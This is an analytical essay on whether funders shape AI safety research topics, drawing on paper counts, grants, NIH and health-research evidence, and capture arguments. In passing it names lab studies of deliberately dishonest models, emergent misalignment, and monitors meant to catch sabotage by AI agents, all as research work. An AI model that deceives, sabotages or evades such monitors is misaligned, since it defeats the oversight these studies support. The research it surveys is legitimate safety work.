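Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, OpenAI's system cards now contain a large amount of the safety work that it makes public. Companies may also study harms that arise as people use their products without publishing the results. They hold the usage records, and Strauss and colleagues argue that fear of lawsuits discourages them from sharing such data. The study's figures therefore describe what companies publish, which may differ from what their staff work on.

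A different sample of institutions might have given different results. This one has no nonprofits, government institutes or foreign universities, although ETO once ranked Oxford among the ten institutions with the most highly cited safety articles. Google accounts for 63% of the companies' adjusted papers, so the corporate average mostly reflects one company. Many of the universities' AI professors have also had industry grants. If such grants shift academics' research towards the companies' topics, a comparison by employer will understate the effect of funding.

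### The citation comparison

The companies' papers receive far more citations than the universities'.

| Institution | Generative AI papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, including the rest of Google | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| All five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
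| All six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

For safety papers alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations than any of the universities. Even with topic held constant, Strauss and colleagues estimate that a company paper has about a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with 2% or less for a university paper.

That estimate does not adjust for a paper's age, although older papers have had longer to collect citations. It also depends heavily on single papers. For example, the data omit a 2022 OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations and would raise OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters.

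How neglected a topic looks can depend on whether we count papers or citations, which measure how much attention the topic gets. In the eight areas of harm, the companies have less than a third as many papers as the universities but slightly more citations in total, about 5,300 compared with 5,000. Finance and medicine account for more than half of the companies' citations.

### Three companies' safety papers in 2024

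An earlier study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), covers only companies but uses narrower categories. It includes 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked there, and if it could help developers build AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse.

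Delaney and colleagues also predicted how company research would change, based on three incentives: reputation, regulation, and whether the research makes the company's products more useful.

| Topic | What it covers | Papers | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Better use of human judgements in training | 31 | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explaining a model's internal workings | 19 | No large fall |
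| Robustness | Reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | No large fall |
| Power-seeking | Measuring and reducing models' attempts to gain power | 3 | Some growth |
| Honest AI | Getting models to report what they believe | 3 | Some growth |
| Safety by design | New kinds of AI, such as systems with proofs of safety | 2 | Little growth |
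| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 | Some growth |
| Model organisms | Simple models built to show deception or other faults | 1 | Little growth |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 | Little growth |
| Control | Safe use of models that may be misaligned | 0 | Some growth |

Human feedback, the largest topic, also has the clearest commercial benefit, because it makes chatbots more helpful. Research on model organisms offers little commercial benefit, and it could alarm the public, encourage regulation, and expose a company to lawsuits by showing that it knew about a defect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that governments and philanthropists may need to support such work.

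Incentives are a plausible explanation for the distribution, but the study has no comparison group. The 2026 dataset of conference papers described in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* allows a rough comparison. Control, multi-agent safety and model organisms make up 59 of its 2,328 safety papers, or 2.5%. At that rate, the companies' 80 papers would be expected to include two on these topics, and Delaney and colleagues found one. The periods and definitions differ, but these topics were evidently rare at the conferences too, so their rarity at companies is weak evidence that corporate incentives are the cause.

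The zero for multi-agent safety partly reflects the search method. Google DeepMind had published relevant work, including a set of tests for cooperation called Melting Pot, but the search missed these papers because their titles lacked the right keywords, their first authors were from elsewhere, or they did not appear on the company's website.

Strauss and colleagues say their results broadly confirm those of Delaney and colleagues. But Delaney and colleagues' study can't confirm that companies neglect harms from AI systems in use, because it excluded research on those systems. Strauss and colleagues also took some of their OpenAI and Anthropic records from Delaney and colleagues' collection, so the two studies are not fully independent.

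### What the companies have published since

Arb Research lists 48 outputs from the three companies for 2025. The list shows which topics have appeared, but it is selective and includes policy documents, so it isn't a reliable measure of each topic's share of the companies' research.

The prediction about model organisms looks wrong. Anthropic tested lie detectors on a collection of models deliberately made to be dishonest, and OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave on one narrow task makes it misbehave more widely. Delaney and colleagues had allowed that Anthropic, which pioneered this research, might continue it against its incentives, but they had not expected the topic to attract companies in general.

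The companies have also worked on control and honesty, as predicted. Anthropic published a test of whether monitors can catch sabotage by AI agents. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both studied whether a model's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour, and Google DeepMind examined how hard it is to evaluate deception detectors. None of the titles Arb Research lists for the three companies is clearly about multi-agent safety or safety by design, so the prediction of little growth in those areas has been right so far.

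Some changes in research topics have scientific rather than commercial causes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, after disappointing results on practical tasks. Interpretability has also begun to overlap with testing. In 2026 Anthropic described a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text, and used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. A classifier that allows one label per paper would count such work as either interpretability or testing, but not both.

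It is less clear whether safety's share of the companies' published research has grown. For *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, Lennart Finke had a language model classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. But one reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research on a separate blog, which Finke did not include. Another noted that companies rarely publish research that improves their best models, so the safety share of publications can't show how they divide their staff's time.

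### Grants and papers by topic

To compare topics by funder, one can also ask whether money and papers go to the same places. The author of the 2026 dataset on AI safety's history did this by matching itemised grants with keyword counts of arXiv papers. Interpretability stands out. The dataset records about $1 million in grants for it, while the number of matching papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. The author measured the mismatch as

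gap = papers on the topic / (grants for the topic × average papers per dollar)

A topic with an average number of papers for its funding has a gap of 1. Interpretability has a gap of about 37, so it has about 37 times as many papers as expected from its grants.

If interpretability received the average grant funding per paper, it would have about $38 million in grants, $37 million more than the dataset records. That gap is not very large for the field, since it is less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.

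The researchers' salaries must have totalled far more than $1 million. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time staff work on sparse coding, the branch of interpretability that includes sparse autoencoders. Even at $100,000 each, 50 people would cost $5 million a year, about five times the total of all interpretability grants in the dataset since 2005.

In-house research probably explains much of this. Anthropic had 12 of the interpretability papers in Delaney and colleagues' collection, and its salaries appear in no grant record. A company team of 20, at $500,000 per person a year, would cost $40 million over four years, enough to close the gap. The dataset also keeps investments separate from grants. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, raised $50 million from investors, which would more than close the gap by itself.

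Grants for general support create the same problem because they can't be assigned to one topic. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes commitments from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others to help a safety research nonprofit expand in four areas. Fellowships are also hard to classify by topic. The dataset counts them as field-building, which makes up $326 million, or 43%, of its itemised funding, but fellows may write interpretability papers.

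The recipient of such a grant may choose the research topics. For its winter 2025 programme, which supported about 80 fellows, MATS deliberately reduced the share of research on interpretability and increased the share on evaluations, oversight and control. Records of who funded MATS would not show this change.

Missing records could matter just as much. The dataset's itemised grants from Open Philanthropy add up to about $128 million less than the dataset's yearly totals for that funder. If a tenth of the missing money went to interpretability, the gap would fall from 37 to around 3 or 4.

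The number of papers is also uncertain. The author first searched for the bare word "interpretability", which matched many general machine learning papers. Dropping that term cut the count severalfold, and so would have narrowed the gap.

For other topics, the way grants are coded can make funding look unusually high. Evaluations have $97 million in itemised grants, but two-thirds of that is the budgets of Canada's and Australia's safety institutes and money for the EU's AI Office, all assigned to that one topic. Governance also has more money than one would expect from its arXiv papers, probably because policy groups publish many of their reports elsewhere. These mismatches reflect how the data were recorded more than what funders prefer.

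### Funders named for each line of research

Arb Research's 2025 survey links funders with topics more directly. It divides technical safety into 74 lines of research and names funders for most of them. It lists large AI companies as funders for at least 41 of the 74, but for none of the 12 lines on theory or on systems that are safe by construction. It lists Coefficient Giving, under its current or former name, for at least 25 of the 74, including three of those 12.

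Companies are the main funders listed for methods that developers can use in ordinary training and deployment, such as data filtering, synthetic data and filters that block harmful requests. Some research on models' values and strange behaviour has philanthropic funders listed but no companies. This fits Delaney and colleagues' view that companies favour safety research that also improves their products.

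The pattern is weaker than it looks from the counts, because seven of the 12 lines without company funding have no named funder. The lists of funders are also incomplete. For emergent misalignment, the survey names only Coefficient Giving, though elsewhere it lists OpenAI's own research on the subject. Arb Research spent about two hours on each line. It gives few funding amounts, so a small grant counts the same as a large research team. Coefficient Giving also funded the survey, and Arb Research may have found its grants more easily than company spending.

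### An invented case with two periods

Suppose 400 safety papers credit funder A, and 160 of them (40%) are about interpretability, compared with 100 (25%) of 400 other safety papers. A seems to favour the topic. By a standard statistical test, a difference this large would occur only about six times in a million if topic and funder were unrelated.

The figures look different after a split by date.

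| Period | Papers crediting A | On interpretability | Other papers | On interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 10 (10%) | 250 | 25 (10%) |
| Late | 300 | 150 (50%) | 150 | 75 (50%) |
| Both | 400 | 160 (40%) | 400 | 100 (25%) |

In each period, A's papers are no more likely than the others to be about interpretability. The whole field moved towards the topic, and more of A's papers date from after the move. To correct for this, one can give both groups the same mix of dates. Of all 800 papers, 350 are early and 450 late. With that mix, each group's share would be

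(350 × 0.10 + 450 × 0.50) / 800 = 32.5%

and the difference disappears. The statistical test was right that chance could not explain the original gap, but it couldn't tell a funder's preference from a difference in timing. Dates can also hide a real preference, if a funder that favours a newly popular topic has mostly early papers.

Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic at the three conferences from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability overtook it in 2023. A funder that entered the field in 2024 would therefore appear to favor interpretability even if it chose papers at random.

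### Controls for a real study

A study of whether topics differ by funder should compare papers from the same year, or even the same half-year, because topics change quickly. It should also compare papers from the same conference and similar institutions, because if a funder supports mostly one university, the papers it funds will reflect that university's specialities. It should put papers with several funders in their own group, or at least set a rule for dividing credit among the funders.

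The comparison group matters as much as the controls. If one funder's papers are compared with all "other papers", the second group can include government-funded research, in-house company work, unfunded work and papers whose funders were not identified. A difference between the two groups would be hard to interpret, so each kind of paper should have its own group.

Papers from one laboratory also tend to share a topic, which makes the sample less informative than it looks. If laboratories produce *m* papers each and the correlation between papers from the same laboratory is ρ, then *n* papers carry about as much information as

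n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 400 papers, ten per laboratory and a correlation of 0.3, that is only 108. Researchers who test many topics should also expect false alarms. With 17 topics and the usual 5% threshold, a funder with no preferences would on average show nearly one "significant" difference.

Even with these controls, a difference in topics would not show that the funder caused it, which takes a different kind of study.

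### What the public conference data can support

The 2026 conference dataset would be a good starting point for comparing topics by funder, and its data, code and classification prompts are public. It lists each safety paper's date, conference, topic (one of 17) and a score for how central safety is to the paper, along with any funders the paper credits. The published summary gives totals by topic and by funder, but doesn't break down topics by funder. Anyone could combine the files to get that breakdown and repeat the two-period comparison with real papers.

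Because only 120 papers credit Open Philanthropy, a test for differences in their topics could reliably detect only large ones. Interpretability makes up 28% of all the safety papers. Its share of the papers crediting Open Philanthropy would have to be about 12 percentage points higher or lower for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the gap would have to be larger if many of the papers came from the same laboratories. Only 215 safety papers predate 2024, and at the average rate about 11 of them would credit Open Philanthropy, so a comparison by period would mostly cover 2024 to 2026.

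The researchers would first need to fill the gaps in the dataset's list of funders, because the comparison group could include papers that Coefficient Giving funded. They should also check a sample of the language model's topic labels by hand. Random errors at the same rate for every funder will make real differences look smaller, while a higher error rate on one funder's papers could make a difference appear where none exists.

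With the same files, a researcher could compare, year by year, the topics of safety papers that have authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic with the topics of those that have no company author. Because all the papers passed review at the same three conferences, medical schools would distort the result less than they do in Strauss and colleagues' data. The comparison would still miss whatever the companies publish only on their own websites. Among philanthropic funders, only Open Philanthropy has enough papers for a test.

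## Whether funding changes what researchers study

Suppose that papers crediting a funder are more often about interpretability than other papers from the same year, conference and kind of institution. This could have at least four explanations. The funder may have chosen people who already worked on interpretability (*selection*), or its money may have drawn people into the topic (*steering*). Researchers may have taken up interpretability before they applied, because they expected it to attract money (*anticipation*). Or the funder and the researchers may both have reacted to the same thing, such as a new technique that made the topic look promising (a *shared cause*).

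These explanations make different predictions about what happens when money arrives or stops.

| Explanation | When money arrives | When money stops |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Funded researchers keep their topics and publish more | They keep their topics but publish less, or leave the field |
| Steering | Funded researchers change topic after the award | They return to their old topics or follow the next funder |
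| Anticipation | Applicants change topic before the award, even if they don't win it | Researchers leave the topic once they expect the money to end |
| Shared cause | Funded and unfunded researchers change topic together | Topics stay the same |

Comparing grant winners with rejected applicants can miss the effect of funding on researchers who change topic before they apply. Suppose 100 researchers apply for grants to study deception by AI systems, and 60 of them took up the subject in order to apply. If the funder picks 20 winners without regard to their history, about 60% of each group will have changed topic. The comparison will then show no effect, although the prospect of money led 60 people to change topic.

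Steering can also be hard to detect after funding ends, because someone who has spent three years learning a subject may stay with it if switching back would take as much effort as the original move. If researchers return to their old topics, that is good evidence that the funding steered them, but staying doesn't rule it out.

### The price of a new direction

The best estimate of how readily scientists change topic for money comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offered grants for particular subjects. According to ACSH, a science advocacy group that summarised a draft of the article, Myers compared the wording of each scientist's past abstracts with the stated aims of each grant call to measure how much the scientist would have to change topic to take the money.

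The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that larger budgets attracted more applicants to a funding call, but that similarity to the call had a much larger effect. Being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile.

Drafts of the article also estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change what they study. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a change of one standard deviation, which Myers considered small, takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. As an example of a small change, ACSH describes a scientist who switches from a vaccine for one virus to a vaccine for another, using the same animals and approach.

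The exact price is doubtful. ACSH also gives $1 million a year, but describes it as an award about 65% larger. If a fourfold increase costs $1 million a year, the original grant was about $330,000 a year. If a 65% increase costs that much, the original was about $1.5 million a year. Typical grants under these calls were $2 million to $3 million over four years, or $500,000 to $750,000 a year, which fits neither. In the abstract of the published article, the amount needed for a small move is described only as "a substantial amount of funding".

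ACSH reports that many researchers went back to their main interests when the grant ended, so the NIH steered them only while it funded them. Even so, Myers found that targeted calls may attract more productive scientists, which could more than offset the extra cost of steering.

Funding without a prescribed topic may have a different effect. *Off the beaten path*, a study of why scientists enter new fields, cites Azoulay and colleagues' finding that funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which is known for backing people instead of specific projects, encouraged biomedical scientists to explore new lines of research. Scientists may therefore be more willing to change topics than Myers's results suggest, provided they can choose the new topic themselves.

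If changing what AI safety researchers study cost as much as it does with NIH grants, most AI safety grants would be far too small to do it. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants averaged about $43,000. With grants that size, a funder would mostly be selecting people who already wanted to do the work.

But the price is probably lower in AI safety. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment and years of experiments. AI experiments are quick, as *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out in Transformer, an AI news outlet whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. A researcher can also often use the same models and code for a new question. Many people in the field are at the start of their careers and have little to give up, whereas Myers's applicants were scientists with a publication record. Transformer reports that applications to the MATS fellowship rose about twentyfold in three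 years. Through its choice of mentors, MATS could influence what these newcomers study at much less than $1 million each.

NIH scientists could also seek money for their own ideas from the same agency. An AI safety researcher whom Coefficient Giving turns down has fewer other sources of funding, which gives the funder more influence.

### When public money falls and private money replaces it

Myers studied offers of new money, whereas *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, examines what happens when existing money disappears. Its opening example is the US government's 2004 cut to DARPA's budget for university computer science research, from $214 million to $123 million. The government gave the growth of corporate funding as one reason for the cut.

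Babina and colleagues used records of everyone paid by research grants at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017. They found 61 federal programmes, each tied to a narrow field, whose funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later recovered. A cut that soon reverses probably reflects a budget dispute in Congress more than a loss of scientific promise, so it is less likely that the same cause led to both the cut and any change in what researchers studied.

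About 1,300 researchers had received more than half of their funding from one of these programmes before the cut. Babina and colleagues compared them with 16,700 researchers who depended on programmes without such a cut:

effect = (after − before, for researchers hit by a cut) − (after − before, for the others)

The subtraction removes changes that affected both groups, such as a general rise in patenting. The calculation also adjusts for differences between lead researchers and for anything that affected a whole university department in a given year.

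| Outcome | Effect of the cut |
|---|---|
| Total research funding | Fell by 14% |
| Private funding, in fields that receive any | Rose by 29% |
| Publications | Fell by about 15% |
| Chance of founding a high-tech start-up | Fell by about 80% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled |

The lost publications tended to be basic research with many citations, while the extra patents tended to have few and more often belonged to companies. When a company owned a patent from university research, it had also funded that research in over 40% of cases, compared with 1.6% expected by chance. Babina and colleagues think the main reason is that companies' contracts often claim rights to the results, while federal grants generally leave researchers free to publish or commercialise their work.

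The design is strong, but some outcomes are rare. In a normal year about 0.23% of researchers founded a high-tech start-up, which would be three people in a group of 1,300. The 80% fall in start-up founding is therefore less certain than the 15% fall in publications.

The study also can't fully separate the loss of money from the change of funder, since both happened at once. A loss of money alone should have reduced patents as well as papers, so the rise in patents suggests that the source of the money mattered. "Private" funding may include some nonprofits, because one of the article's definitions covers them.

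The result is a reason to expect that a shift from public to company money would reduce open, basic research in AI safety. Babina and colleagues did not measure research topics, so the result is little evidence about whether funding changes them. They also counted only publications in PubMed, which leaves out most computer science. Philanthropic funders of AI safety have no product to patent, so replacing government grants with money from Coefficient Giving might not have the same effect.

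### Industry sponsors and health research

Most other evidence on funding and topics comes from comparing what different sponsors support. Researchers at the University of Sydney reviewed such work, and the university's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) describes how tobacco, drug, food, mining, chemical and alcohol companies steered research away from the questions most relevant to public health.

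*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports a typical example from food research. Fabbri and colleagues found that 40% of the food company-sponsored projects they examined dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, while 10% dealt with highly processed food. Blaming lack of exercise suits food companies, but these percentages alone don't show how much the companies' priorities differ from other funders', since publicly funded research might have a similar balance.

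*Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (2017) compared the topics of cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, and found no significant difference between those with and without industry funding. However, few of the studies disclosed a food industry sponsor, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

Studies of universities also disagree. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites some studies in which working with industry skewed academic agendas towards companies' needs and others in which it did not. Many of these studies relied on surveys or interviews, and researchers may not notice what influences their choice of topic. Studies of direct ties can also miss indirect influence, such as when an academic without company funding takes up a question that company-funded colleagues made popular.

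These studies make it plausible that companies favour research topics that suit them. They are much weaker evidence that funding changes what researchers study, because a food company that sponsors exercise research could have found scientists who already thought exercise was important.

### How far selection can go by itself

Funding can also change a field without steering any researcher. Holman and Bruner simulated this with a company that funds researchers whose methods favour its drug.

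Each simulated researcher chooses whether to test the drug or no treatment. No treatment is better, with a true success rate of 50% against the drug's 45%. But each researcher's method has its own bias, drawn at random, so some would measure a success rate for the drug well above 45%. The company funds anyone whose method would give the drug a success rate above 48%. If the biases have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, about 27% of researchers qualify, or five or six out of 20.

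Everyone shares results and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability, and funding doesn't enter into their reasoning. Occasionally a researcher leaves and a newcomer takes over. The newcomer copies the method of researcher *k* with probability

E_k / (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ)

where E is the number of trials that each researcher runs per round. Suppose that 20 researchers run 75 trials each and five of them have methods that favour the drug. A newcomer has a 25% chance of copying one of the five. If the company pays for 100 more trials for each of them, the chance becomes

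5 × 175 / (15 × 75 + 5 × 175) = 44%

The funded methods therefore spread with each replacement. The company isn't responsible for every wrong consensus, though. Even with no funding, communities with more varied methods reached the right answer less often.

An independent funder can make the problem worse. Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that supports the most productive researchers. Company money raises productivity, so the researchers who receive it may also qualify for public money. In their example, an agency that required 110 trials per round would fund only the five researchers the company already supports. They contrast this with a policy of ignoring trials that the company paid for.

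Several parts of the model fit AI safety. Researchers disagree about methods, newcomers learn from established mentors, and companies and philanthropic funders can choose whom to support. The warning about independent funders seems especially relevant. A foundation that judges applicants by their publications will tend to favour those who had free access to a company's AI models, and may unintentionally reinforce the company's choices about whom to support.

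Other parts of the model fit AI safety less well. The simulation has a correct answer, so an outsider can tell when the community has gone wrong. In AI safety, nobody knows the right mix of interpretability, control and theory, so a funder that shifts the mix could be correcting a mistake. The model also assumes a fixed number of researchers, whereas a funder in a growing field can add people to one topic without taking them from another. The simulation shows that selection alone can bias a field, but estimating the size of the effect in AI safety would require data on who trains whom and who pays for the training.

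### What funders ask for

Calls for proposals are the most direct evidence of what funders want. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research, for example, included a list of research areas. Anthropic requires its fellows' projects to fit its own research priorities. Applicants know these preferences before they start, so they can shape their proposals to match before funders select among them.

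A funder's published list of topics may repeat what the field already considers important, since grantmakers talk to researchers. One way to check is to count how many safety papers from the year before a call would have qualified for it. If 90% would have, the call could hardly move researchers between topics, although it could still bring in people from outside the field. If only 30% would have, the funder was asking for work that differed from most of what the field was publishing.

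One could then compare the growth of listed and unlisted topics. Suppose that in the two years after a call, papers on the listed topics rise from 200 to 320, while papers on similar unlisted topics rise from 200 to 290. The listed topics grew by 60% and the others by 45%, so the call might explain the difference of 15 percentage points, or about 30 papers. But funders try to pick promising topics, so the listed ones might have grown faster without the call. The comparison is convincing only if both groups grew at the same rate before the call.

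Myers's measure of similarity would help here too. Most safety researchers have abstracts online, so anyone could calculate how close each person's earlier work was to a funding call and whether their later papers moved towards it. If most grant winners were already close and their later papers moved no closer, selection would be the better explanation.

The topics a funding call omits may matter as much as those it includes. According to Transformer, US federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research. A topic that doesn't interest the main philanthropic funder, as most agent foundations work didn't, may therefore have no large funder.

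### Forums, career advice and prizes

Funding is only one of the influences on a young field. Some scholars describe AI safety as an *epistemic community*, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. In their interpretation, four practices hold it together: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. A typical newcomer might join a student group, read about catastrophic risks on a forum, follow advice to work on them, and take a job at an AI company. By the time the newcomer applies for a grant, the community has shaped what she considers important.

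On this account, a link between funder and topic could have a shared cause, the forums that both the funder's staff and the applicants read. Campos and Schiff similarly trace many of the field's ideas to two small organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and cite the criticism that AI safety is close to a monoculture.

Prizes are a clearer example of funding influencing what researchers study. A prize is awarded for finished research, so all entrants must choose their topics before they know whether they will be paid. If 100 people enter and five win, the prize may have influenced 100 choices of topic, but at most five papers will acknowledge the sponsor.

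This kind of interpretive research is good at identifying how influence could spread, but it can't show how much of the field's agenda each practice explains, because it has no comparison group of similar people who never saw the forums or the prizes. The influence it describes may also be ordinary, since any field has shared values and preferred methods, and young physicists also get their sense of what matters from teachers and colleagues.

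### The FTX collapse as an experiment

When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, its Future Fund closed, and organisations, individual researchers and media projects lost a funder within days. This was close to an experiment because the cause had nothing to do with the quality of anyone's safety research. If the Future Fund had been steering researchers, they would probably have changed topic afterwards.

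The event is a poor test. The fund's AI safety grants totaled between $19 million and $32 million, depending on the definition, and many of them did not pay for research papers. Suppose a study compared 40 research grantees who lost support with 40 similar researchers who had other funders. If 20% of the comparison group changed topic over the next two years, about 48% of the FTX group would have to do so for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

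Other money arrived quickly. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave about $80 million to $90 million in 2023, several times the Future Fund's AI safety grants. The British government announced its £100 million taskforce that April. These totals don't show which of the Future Fund's grantees found new support. But if three-quarters of them did, and only the rest had any reason to change topic, a difference of 28 percentage points would shrink to 7. The study would then need about 570 people in each group instead of 40.

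The new philanthropic money also came from funders with similar views. The Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund all cared about catastrophic risks from AI, so a researcher who moved between them could usually keep the same topic. Even if funders strongly influenced what researchers studied, a change of funder would not reveal it, because both funders would favour the same topics. A better test would require a new funder with different priorities.

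OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, which changed what researchers could study and what the public wanted to know. A comparison group corrects for this only if ChatGPT affected both groups equally. It may not have, because grantees who had just lost their income were freer to take up new subjects than people in the middle of a three-year grant.

The collapse is better evidence about how much grantees depended on their funder than about whether funding changed what they studied. Researchers could still investigate changes in topic by asking each former grantee what they had planned, what they did next, and what their new funder required. Even a dozen detailed case histories would show whether steering happened at all, though not how often.

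### Corporate capture

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies can distort the evidence about their products without fraud, by withholding unwelcome findings, publishing favourable ones, drawing attention to other causes of a problem, and funding outside researchers whose views happen to suit them. As these researchers succeed, they gain prestige, and their questions become more influential.

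The evidence of steering is more direct within companies. Four Meta employees told the US Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data on children who used Meta's virtual reality devices. They also alleged that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

Transformer quotes a former OpenAI employee on the company's review of papers and blog posts before publication. Policy, communications and legal staff looked for unflattering implications, and most of the feedback from outside the research team was about appearances. "It definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on," the employee said. This is anticipation inside a company, with researchers avoiding projects they expect to have trouble publishing.

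One anonymous employee's account can't show how common this is. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled that researchers could still do work without a commercial use as the commercial side grew, though he thought this had probably changed. Transformer reported that OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their publication rules from around 2022. A study could follow employees who worked at either company before and after that change to see whether their research topics shifted.

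The argument is harder to extend to all company safety research, because companies have published studies of deceptive models, which could easily alarm customers and regulators. Transformer suggests that companies advertise the dangers to present themselves as the responsible developers, which would still fit the capture argument. But if publishing and withholding such findings both count as signs of capture, publications can't settle the question. The argument can be tested only if it makes a prediction that could fail, such as that companies will suppress findings that would delay a product launch.

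### Philanthropic capture

A similar argument applies to donors. Much of it concerns Anthropic, whose co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Some of this money is likely to go to organisations that evaluate or criticise AI companies. Critics inside the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good, say this would weaken oversight even if everyone acted in good faith. They argue that capture begins when dependence on a donor makes an organisation less able to publish findings against the donor's interests, even if it never needs to publish any. They compare this to a drug company funding the institute that tests its drugs.

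Employees and former employees of one company share friends, advisers, information and a financial interest in its success. If they all fund what seems sensible to them, groups whose work helps companies release models safely may grow faster than groups that want to slow AI development, even if no donor gives instructions. Holman and Bruner describe the same mechanism with a drug company as the funder.

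The critics predict that within five years, money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of funding for safety nonprofits, and organisations that recommend binding limits on AI development will grow more slowly than the rest. Passing 40% would show dependence, which is necessary for this kind of capture but doesn't prove that it has happened. Slower growth among the organisations that recommend binding limits would be stronger evidence, but it could also mean that donors honestly found their work less convincing. The critics accept that growing government funding and new foundations could prevent the problem.

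A narrower complaint comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. He called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academic researchers, gave a more ordinary explanation, in which students' need for advisers matters as much as funders' need for people to fund.

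### The reply from history

MIRI's history gives some support to the usual reply that funders back work researchers already thought important. MIRI was founded in 2000 to speed up the development of advanced AI. It turned to the risks in 2005, after its staff realised that such a system could do great harm. Campos and Schiff attribute the change to this realisation and not to a donor. Open Philanthropy began making large AI safety grants only about a decade later, so its money can't explain the change.

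The reply is a good answer to the charge that donors bought people's opinions, but it doesn't address the charge that they chose which opinions would spread. MIRI had a small circle of private donors from early on, and other approaches to AI risk may have disappeared because nobody paid for them. Morganroth, the cardiologist whom drug companies funded, also believed in his method before he received their money. If a funder supports one group of sincere researchers and not another, the first group will grow.

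Comparing work before and after a grant is more informative for established researchers than for newcomers. A professor who studied robustness for ten years before her first philanthropic grant clearly chose the subject herself, but a student who enters the field through a fellowship may have no earlier work to compare.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The most useful missing record is a list of unsuccessful applicants, for comparison with the winners. A funder could also hold a lottery among proposals it finds equally good. Chance alone would then decide who was funded, which would remove selection and most factors that influence both funding and topic choice. With 200 applicants, half of them funded, and 30% of the unfunded half changing topic, a study would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 20 percentage points in how often the two groups changed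 topic.

A lottery would still miss researchers who change topics in anticipation of funding, since everyone in it has already applied. To measure that effect, a funder could announce several topics in a random order, a few months apart, and count new papers and preprints on each one before it awards any grants. Funders may dislike delaying a call they consider urgent, but they often stagger calls already because their staff can't review everything at once.

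Unrestricted grants offer another test. If researchers who receive several years of salary without conditions soon leave their old topics, earlier funders had probably kept them on those topics. If they stay, selection is the more likely explanation. The test is easiest to interpret for people who previously had narrow project grants. Asking researchers directly would be cheaper, but their answers may leave out influences they haven't noticed.

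For work inside companies, outsiders would need a list of the projects that staff proposed or began and what happened to each. If a company published 80% of the projects that reflected well on its models and 30% of those that reflected badly, that would be strong evidence of filtering, particularly if independent reviewers rated the two groups equally sound. The list would still omit projects that nobody proposed, so outsiders would also have to ask staff, in confidence, which ideas they had dropped.
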